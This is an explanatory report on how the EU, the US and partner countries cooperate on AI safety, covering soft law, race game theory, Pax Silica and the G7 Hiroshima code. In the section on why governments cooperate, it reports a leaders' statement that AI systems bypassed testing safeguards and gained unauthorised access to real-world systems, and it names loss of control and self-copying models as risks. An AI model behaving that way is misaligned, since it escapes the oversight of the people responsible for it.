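# International cooperation on AI safety among the EU, the US and partner countries, and the legal form it takes

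## How governments cooperate on AI safety and what makes a commitment binding

Governments cooperate on AI safety, often with AI companies, to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Most of this cooperation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments agree on what companies should test before releasing such a model, warn one another about accidents, compare testing methods and, more rarely, accept rules that a court can apply. The European Union and the United States have taken part in most of these efforts since 2019, alongside the UK, Japan, Canada and a changing group of other countries.

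Nearly all of the agreements governments have reached on AI safety are non-binding commitments, which are promises by a state or company that carry political weight but create no legal duty. Lawyers call this soft law. A binding rule, or hard law, is a legal duty under a treaty or statute, and breaking it has legal consequences. The main binding texts on AI are a Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act.

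### Why governments cooperate

The most obvious reason for governments to cooperate on AI safety is that harm crosses borders. A model built in one country can help a user in a second country attack a hospital network in a third. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Seven weeks later the signatories of the French-led *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) agreed that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They listed loss of control as one of those risks, meaning a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

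Governments also cooperate because most have no frontier developer at home to regulate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the US holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, including those in the EU, share the remaining 10 per cent or so. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), these countries can either adopt foreign systems and accept that the state controlling them may restrict the service or hold back the best models, or limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models.

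The governments that most want common rules often have the least AI development of their own to restrain. Neither the US nor China signed the September statement. When the leading powers stay out, a text covers most frontier development only if the companies themselves sign, as several American companies did in Paris.

### The fear of falling behind

The leading countries have their own reason to hesitate, since they might lose the lead by being cautious. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that pausing AI development would give China an advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning as a game between two countries. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) Each country either races, putting speed ahead of safety, or holds back. Higher numbers are better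 for the country concerned.

| | Country B is cautious | Country B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A is cautious** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Country A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Country A does better by racing whatever B does. If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact size.

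Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reproduce this table to argue against it. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because haste raises the risk of catastrophe for both sides. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance if rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project. With these numbers, racing and caution have the same payoff against a cautious rival, but racing still beats caution by 1 to 0 against a rival who races, so the incentive to race is weaker but still there. They also argue that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

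Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable outcomes, and each country prefers to cooperate if it can count on the other to do the same.

A risk of catastrophe can turn the first kind of game into the second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose we add that risk to the payoffs in the table above and assume, for simplicity, that it is the same whether one country races or both, and that each country loses L in a catastrophe. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × L. This falls below 3, the reward for mutual caution, once L exceeds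 about 2.7, which is less than the prize for winning alone. Against a rival who is racing, however, racing is still worth 1.7 more than caution, because the danger is the same either way. Above this threshold for L, mutual caution is therefore stable, but only if each country believes the other will be cautious.

The model used by Roussel and colleagues also varies the gap between the two countries, the advantage the winner gains and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. A race is hardest to avoid when the two countries are nearly level. In some conditions, the leader pauses but the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also traces unsafe development to the player who is behind. In the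 game used there, unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, and mutual safety yields more overall only if the accumulated risk can rise above about 13 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman hold that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, a treaty helps mainly by reassuring each side that the other is complying, which depends on verification. Fortune reports that a July 2026 letter on slowing AI development called for tools to verify that a slowdown is happening, with the same rules for every company at the same time. Few of the commitments governments have made so far involve slowing down. Most involve testing, reporting and exchanging information, which require a leading country to give up much less than a pause would.

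### What the legal words mean

A declaration is a joint statement of aims, which governments usually issue at the end of a meeting. They can agree on it in a few weeks and publish it the same day, because no parliament has to vote. A code of conduct is a list of practices that companies or states should follow. Joining is normally voluntary, and a company that ignores the code risks its reputation but not a fine.

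A treaty is a written agreement under international law between states, or between states and bodies such as the EU, whatever its title. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that whether a text binds the parties depends on their intention, which lawyers look for in the wording and formalities. The governments behind the Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 agreement on security and human rights in Europe, showed that they did not intend it to be legally binding by specifying that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

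Signing a treaty and ratifying it are separate steps. Signing shows that a state intends to join, and the state should not meanwhile act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The state accepts the treaty's duties by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved. Those duties bind it once the treaty is in force, which often requires a minimum number of ratifications. In the US, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so the country can sign one and go years without being bound by the duties in its text.

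A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It applies directly to people and companies, and courts and regulators enforce it. A treaty binds states, which often have to pass their own laws before it affects companies. The AI Act is a type of statute that the EU calls a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without further national legislation. It also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, including those based in California.

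### Who acts for the EU and the US

The EU has its own legal personality, so it can sign treaties and join international bodies in the fields where its member states have given it power to act. The European Commission, its executive, generally negotiates. The Council, where the national governments sit, authorises the talks and concludes the treaty, in most cases with the European Parliament's consent. The member states keep their own foreign ministries and can still sign treaties themselves.

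In practice, the EU and its member states often don't join the same agreements. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September 2026 statement, but the leaders of only eight member states did. The signatories of the Paris Call include Finland, France and the Netherlands, but not the EU (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Sometimes both the EU and member states join. Tanner and colleagues record that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands all entered Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, as separate partners in June 2026. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg with 46 member states and, despite its name, is not part of the EU.

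The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, is part of the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. The department's head, Roberto Viola, delivered the EU's statement at the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026.

Responsibility is more scattered in the US. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, is the US version of an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to Tanner and colleagues, CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. But the executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gave the lead on early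 access to new models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and left NIST with a consultative role. The State Department runs Pax Silica, and a White House science adviser spoke for the US at the UN dialogue. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the American participant at the Paris Call meeting.

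The two sides also have different powers. The AI Office's powers come from a statute. The American order lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Binding" and "non-binding" are a coarse pair of labels. Abbott and colleagues replace them with three scales.

Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds its parties. A state harmed by a breach of a binding treaty can make a legal claim and seek reparation, or take proportionate countermeasures. Under a text that carries very little obligation, such as the Helsinki Final Act, it can only protest and apply political pressure. Many treaties fall in between because their drafters soften the duty with phrases such as "endeavour to" or add a right to withdraw.

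Precision is how exactly the rules define the conduct they require, permit or forbid. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is highly precise because it sets detailed rules for its parties. The least precise promises are so general that nobody can tell whether a state has kept them. If there is no court to interpret a vague rule, the states it was meant to restrain interpret it themselves.

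Delegation is how far the parties to an agreement let a third party interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes or make further rules. In 2000 Abbott and colleagues ranked the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPs) high on this scale because WTO panels and an appellate tribunal could rule on disputes under it. In December 2019, after the US had blocked new appointments, the tribunal lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. Delegation can therefore weaken in practice even if the treaty text stays the same.

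How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The early European competition rules were vague, and became a detailed body of law because courts and the Commission had the power to fill them in. Abbott and colleagues consider this mix of loose rules and strong delegation a common and effective response to uncertainty, which makes it relevant to AI, whose abilities change faster than drafters can write rules.

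The definition of a "legalized" agreement deliberately leaves out the content of the rules and whether parties comply with them. Content is excluded because a declaration and a treaty can contain the same words. Compliance is excluded because, if it were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether legal form improves it.

### The nine cases

The table gives the position in early December 2026, with founding or signing dates where membership has changed. Counts can differ between sources. For the Paris Call, Stanciuc names six governments, while the Government of the Netherlands lists nine, the figure used here. "The Network" is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

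| Case | Members or signatories | Legal form | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council (2021) | The EU and the US | Non-binding joint statements | Yes | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process (2023) | The seven G7 countries and the EU | Non-binding principles and a code of conduct for companies | Yes | Yes |
| AI summits, Bletchley Park to New Delhi (2023–2026) | Varies; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park | Non-binding declarations | Yes | Yes, but did not sign the Paris text of 2025 |
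| Company promises, chiefly the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | AI companies, 16 at the start | Non-binding promises by companies | Not a party | Not a party; American companies signed |
| The Network (2024) | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Non-binding technical cooperation | Yes | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (first session 2026) | All 193 UN member states | Non-binding forum | Takes part without being a UN member | Yes |
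| – with the G20 AI Principles (2019) | 19 countries and the EU | Non-binding principles | Yes | Yes |
| – and the World AI Cooperation Organization (2026) | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Agreement among states to set up an organisation | No | No |
| Paris Call (2026) | Nine governments, plus companies | Non-binding declaration | No; three member states signed | No |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Council of Europe members and other states that join | Treaty | Signed in 2024 | Signed in 2024 |
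| EU AI Act (2024) | The 27 EU member states | Statute | Yes | No; covers American companies active in the EU |

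## The direct channel between the EU and the US

The EU and the US have worked together on AI directly, outside larger groups such as the G7, in two main ways. From 2021 to 2024 they ran a Trade and Technology Council, where officials tried to agree on how to describe and measure AI risks. AI then came up mostly in arguments about tariffs until June 2026, when the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on. Neither the council nor Pax Silica created a legal duty, and Pax Silica has very little to do with safety.

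### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the US launched the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) at a summit in Brussels in June 2021. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative chaired it with two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission, and they held six meetings in under three years. Between meetings, officials worked in ten groups on subjects ranging from export controls to clean technology. The group on technology standards handled AI. The TTC could not change the law on either side, so its results were limited to joint statements and officials' work to follow them up.

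In December 2022 the TTC published its *Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management*. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and NIST was finishing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, so a company selling in both markets might have had to describe and test the same system twice, using different terms. The roadmap set out three lines of work, and each got its own expert group in 2023. One group compiled shared definitions. Another compared technical standards and the tools for measuring whether a system is trustworthy. The third was to monitor existing and emerging risks with a tracker based on evidence about incidents and harms.

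The roadmap's first and most concrete result was a shared vocabulary. The TTC published a list of 65 terms with definitions in May 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. Definitions are easier to agree on than methods of measurement, and the plans for shared metrics and a risk tracker had produced nothing comparable in public by the last ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024. The two sides had also agreed to do joint research on using AI for weather forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and farming.

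At the last TTC meeting, in Leuven, the EU and the US announced a dialogue between the EU's new AI Office and the American AI safety institute, now CAISI, on methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. This was the closest the TTC came to testing frontier models.

The TTC did not meet again after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) describes it as no longer active. The EU's similar council with India, begun in 2022, still structures their dialogue on AI, so the format can survive. But a body that rests only on joint statements depends on both governments continuing to meet. Neither the EU nor the US had a treaty to withdraw from or a duty to explain why the meetings had stopped.

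### Digital rules in the trade talks

The new administration treated European digital rules as a barrier to trade. In a memorandum early in 2025, it threatened tariffs in response to digital taxes, fines and other practices that it considered discriminatory against American companies. The EU wavered between threatening to retaliate and hinting that it might weaken its rules, according to *From AI to Digital Tax, Europe and US Clash on Tech*, from the think tank CEPA.

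The trade deal the two sides reached that July looked like a truce. It did not mention digital taxes or digital regulation, as CEPA noted in *How America First AI Holds an Open Hand to Europe*. In the fuller joint statement of 21 August 2025, both sides committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not say which barriers were unjustified. The statement names several EU environmental and corporate reporting laws that the US wanted softened, but it does not name the AI Act. A few days later, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission maintained that the EU's right to regulate had never been part of the deal.

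The statement dealt more with AI hardware than with AI rules. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the US to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the US would "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. The Council of the EU gave the trade deal final approval in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

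The EU has since deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, as Tanner and colleagues report. It is hard to say how much American threats contributed, because many European companies had also asked for a delay.

### Pax Silica and the EU's entry

The US launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration. The EU attended as a guest, alongside Taiwan, Canada and the OECD, as NE Global reported in *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*.

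The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", counter dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". They do not name China. Almost every verb is noncommittal, such as "encourage", "support", "seek" and "believe". The closest they come to a promise is to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration is at or near the bottom of each of the three scales of Abbott and colleagues, because it binds nobody, sets no measurable target and has no third party to interpret it.

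The document does not contain the word "safety". It mentions frontier models once, in a list of supply chain links that also includes minerals refining and transport logistics. The signatories call trustworthy systems essential to their security and prosperity, but they do not define "trustworthy" or agree on any testing.

The EU took six months to join, even though the text would not bind it. On 27 March 2026 the member states' representatives failed to authorise the Commission to open negotiations, because France would have voted against. According to Paulic's *Semiconductors*, a report for the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, France worried that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests, that the US would dominate its governance, and that Europe would become too dependent on American technology. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted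 the EU to present a united front towards Washington, according to *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, carried by Newswav. By then several member states had begun to move ahead on their own, which put pressure on the EU to join as a bloc.

The Commission won over the sceptics with a written statement, which Agence Europe described in *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission stated that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that cooperation did not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy, export controls or screening of foreign investment. It also promised to keep the Council informed and to seek its guidance. It said it was joining on the understanding that the August 2025 joint statement guaranteed the EU's access to advanced chips, and that it would ask the US to confirm this, although the joint statement contains only a promise to "endeavor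 to facilitate" exports.

The member states' representatives approved EU participation in the US Pax Silica initiative without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official travelled to the US on 23 June to sign the declaration. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) gives supply security, competitiveness and opportunities for European business as the reasons for signing.

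Ten partners joined around the summit of 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. According to Tanner and colleagues, a call for funding followed, in which the State Department expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, using money repurposed from the American CHIPS Act. The first project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals and to speed up their shipment.

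### The AI Opportunity Partnership

The June summit also produced a text on regulation, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed, including the US. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and hope to ease the flow of venture capital across borders. They also want to advance trusted AI models, open and closed.

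The wording on regulation comes largely from a statement the US and India signed in February 2026, when India joined Pax Silica. *US, India champion pro-innovation AI approach, sign key partnership*, published by Asianet Newsable, quotes a post in which Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, summarised the statement. According to Helberg, both sides pledged to adopt regulation that advances innovation and investment, for the benefit of builders, coders, creators, startups and platforms. In the June version, the signatories only "support" such policies, and the beneficiaries also include workers, citizens and communities.

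MLex, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), summarised the result as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. This describes its emphasis fairly, but the text does not rule out any particular law. A government could keep strict rules on frontier models and argue that they make AI "secure and trusted", another of the stated aims. Like the founding declaration, the statement does not mention evaluations, accidents or loss of control.

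### The San Francisco declaration

In November 2026 the US tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader security pact. On 15 November the US and its partners signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. The signatories linked economic security to national security and agreed to cooperate against economic coercion and supply disruptions.

Reports differ on how many countries signed, but ten is the better figure. The State Department's own statement names the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency PTI published in the Deccan Chronicle, also counts ten. *United States Joins Eight Partners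 in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), published by EconoTimes on the evening of the signing, gives nine, citing the Financial Times. The ten signatories make up well under half of Pax Silica's membership, and none is an EU country. The Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later the same week, but *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times on 3 December, still counted ten.

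The State Department proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that promote innovation
- the use of AI in key industries
- supply chain cooperation
- supply chain security centres
- the security and resilience of technology

None of them is explicitly about testing AI models. The last is the closest to safety, but the declaration is about protecting technology from hostile states and disruption, rather than preventing the harm it could do to people.

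EU countries had raised objections before the signing. *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (Euronews, 2026) reported that these concerned vague definitions, a clash over terminology for superintelligence, and risks to the EU's regulatory autonomy.

The complaint about definitions is understandable because the text defines its terms broadly. 凤凰网 reports that "sensitive technologies" covers software, materials and know-how, as well as the components, raw materials and manufacturing methods behind them. "Critical infrastructure" extends to ports, logistics networks, energy systems and digital platforms. Partners could therefore bring almost any decision about technology into the discussion, including the export controls and investment screening that the Commission had reserved for the EU in June. The terminology for superintelligence raises a related problem.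 The AI Act does not use the term, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models depend on "systemic risk". If the EU endorsed a different vocabulary abroad, it could face disputes over which one should guide policy.

The declaration has no legal force, though, and it contains no common list of controlled technologies. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Europeans worry instead about where the working groups might lead.

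### Supply first, or rules first

Helberg's case for Pax Silica is that no existing grouping was "specifically built to manage the AI economy", as he told the Financial Times in remarks quoted in Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*. He thinks the "digital sovereignty" of some UN texts could lead to "synchronized mediocrity", and he prefers "innovation sovereignty". On this view, allies become secure by building and using AI together, and each has something the others need. For example, the Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines and Germany has precision manufacturing.

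The argument for joining Pax Silica has considerable merit, since Europe does not make enough advanced chips. *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, in The Next Web, gives the European version, which is that joining lets the EU shape the rules from inside. Critics reply that it locks Europe into an AI system and an export-control regime that the US defines.

The critics' position grew stronger in June 2026, the month the EU signed, when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Blablová and colleagues point out that it can do so again with a single decision. European leaders also fear that any part of US policy could change in a deal with China, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026). A promise to "endeavor" to give partners access offers no protection against either. The EU has more control over its own laws, which may be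 why it guards them so closely. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, wants Europe to move faster on AI without weakening its rules, according to Axios's *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

A more direct successor to the TTC may still emerge. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new digital dialogue with Washington, and by early July an EU delegation was in the US to settle its scope, how often it would meet and how senior the participants would be. Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), expected the agenda to include frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. The Commission's spokesperson set one condition in advance: "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

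## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

The EU and the US also work together on AI in the G7, a group of the US, Japan, Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Canada. The EU attends its meetings. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies can now report publicly on how they follow it, and several leading American developers do. The code is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the reports are true.

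### The OECD principles

The code builds on the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies that includes the US and most EU countries. The OECD's members adopted the principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The principles are part of an OECD recommendation, which is not legally binding, although governments that adopt one are expected to act on it.

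Under the five principles for trustworthy AI, AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe. The people and organisations behind it should be accountable for how it works and "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure", as quoted in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023).

The OECD updated its AI principles in 2024 to take account of generative models such as ChatGPT (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The revised text also calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, which is the closest the principles come to addressing loss of control.

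### How the G7 arrived at a code

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. *The Gender Code* (2025) lists the four parts of the process: an analysis of the risks and opportunities of generative AI, a set of guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers, and joint projects on responsible AI. The leaders welcomed the principles and the code that October.

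The code expands the eleven principles for developers into eleven actions. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed the whole package, which includes a version of the principles for everyone who builds, supplies or uses AI. That version adds a twelfth principle on responsible use. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the package the first of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on.

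The G7 agreed on its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in five months, which is fast for an international agreement. The code is meant to guide companies while governments work on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and each jurisdiction may apply it differently. This flexibility helped because the EU could sign up while it was still negotiating the AI Act, and the US could do so without planning a statute.

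### The eleven actions

The last column of the table shows what someone without access to a company's staff or records could find out.

| | What a developer should do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look for risks throughout a system's life, test for them and reduce them, using both internal and independent testers | Partly. Outsiders can test a released model but can't see the earlier tests |
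| 2 | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them | Partly. A reporting channel is visible, but most repairs are not |
| 3 | Publish what each significant new system can and cannot do, with details of safety tests | Yes, though not whether the details are accurate |
| 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments, researchers and the public | Mostly no. Much of this exchange is confidential |
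| 5 | Adopt and publish policies for managing risk, and train staff in them | Yes for publication, no for whether staff follow them |
| 6 | Protect models and other secrets from theft, including by insiders | No, unless a breach becomes public |
| 7 | Watermark or otherwise identify AI-generated content where this is technically feasible | Yes, if the company provides a way to detect the mark |
| 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks | Partly. Papers are public, but budgets often are not |
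| 9 | Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education | Hardly. Projects are visible, but "priority" has no measure |
| 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and use them | Partly. Work in standards bodies leaves a public trace |
| 11 | Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and copyright | Mostly no. Companies rarely publish their training data |

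The code's first action contains most of its content on severe harm. Under it, developers should test systems in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, and consider whether a system could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or interfere with critical infrastructure. The list of risks also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, which was an unusually forward-looking concern for a government text in 2023.

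The code does not set a level of risk at which a company should hold a model back. It calls systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights" unacceptable, but does not define "substantial" or specify who decides. Many of the actions are also qualified by phrases such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible". The easiest actions for outsiders to check mostly involve publishing information. Testing before release and protecting models from theft probably matter more for preventing a catastrophe, but they are harder to check because they happen almost entirely inside the company.

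On Abbott and colleagues' scales of obligation, precision and delegation, the code imposes no legal obligation and specifies topics but not thresholds. It delegated no authority at first, although the G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring how companies applied it.

### How a company reports

G7 ministers acted on that promise in Trento in March 2024. They asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's voluntary application, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

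Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can file a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, or that has endorsed the OECD principles. These conditions exclude China. Bogen and colleagues point out that the conditions also exclude companies from 13 countries whose governments officially support the Hiroshima Process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

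The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven parts:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its advanced systems
- who is responsible internally, and how it handles incidents
- how it identifies AI-generated content
- what research on safety it does or pays for
- how its work benefits people more widely

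Companies answered in their own words, at any length. They could write about a single model or about the whole organisation.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the filing rules. A company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not "assess or verify the substance". The OECD publishes the full report and lists the company, with its logo, under the HAIP Brand. It states that the listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

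A company must file again at least every twelve months. The only penalty is delisting, which the OECD can impose on a company that misses the deadline, gives false information or acts against what it reported. Since the OECD does not check the answers, an employee, journalist or regulator would usually have to expose a false answer before the OECD could delist the company for it.

### What the first reports contained

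In September 2025, the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, especially for assessing society-wide risks (OECD, 2025). The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes how some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Few companies beyond some of the largest used watermarks or similar technical marks, so action 7 was lagging even among companies that reported voluntarily.

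Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who had helped design the questionnaire or might use the results. They found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones.

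Some of this was due to the questionnaire. Many questions asked "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying that it has a policy. The leading model developers, which had the most to report, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and referred readers to their websites. The reports had little in common, as their lengths show, although length is a poor guide to substance. Bogen and colleagues list a 10-page report from Anthropic and a 60-page one from Microsoft.

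Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. These ties are less worrying because the findings were not flattering overall. The more favourable finding, that preparing a report helps a company clarify responsibilities and spot gaps, needs more caution because it relies largely on the companies' own accounts.

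Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies often cited EU legislation in their reports as shaping how they govern AI. Some of the practices they describe in these voluntary reports may therefore exist because a statute requires them, or soon will.

### The 2026 update

The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. According to the OECD (2026), the new version separates model developers from companies that build applications or use AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. This makes it possible to count how many organisations report a given practice.

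The first counts, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, concern agents. Of the 31 organisations that filed between June and September, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach. These figures are better than the first round could provide, but they are still based on what companies say. Filing is also voluntary, and the companies that filed probably have more to show than those that did not.

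Less than three weeks after the launch, the G7 leaders met in Évian and, as Tanner and colleagues note, did not mention the Hiroshima Process in any of their texts. The omission suggests that the process had become less of a priority for the leaders, but companies still filed reports. Unlike the Trade and Technology Council, the process is supported by a permanent organisation, the OECD, whose staff can keep collecting reports whether or not the leaders take an interest.

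### Who has filed and who has not

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft filed in both years. Most of the others are not frontier developers, including the Paris transport operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in 2025.

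Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed a report. Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to file one. Amazon made the same pledge, but its only report dates from October 2025. Fewer than half of the organisations that pledged had a report online by late November. More reports may follow, since the OECD's next analysis will include those submitted up to 15 January 2027.

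Compliance with the twelve-month rule has also been weak. Nine of the 25 organisations that filed in 2025, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21, had passed their deadline without filing again. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised the OECD on the system's design had filed a report.

### A common format, without an auditor

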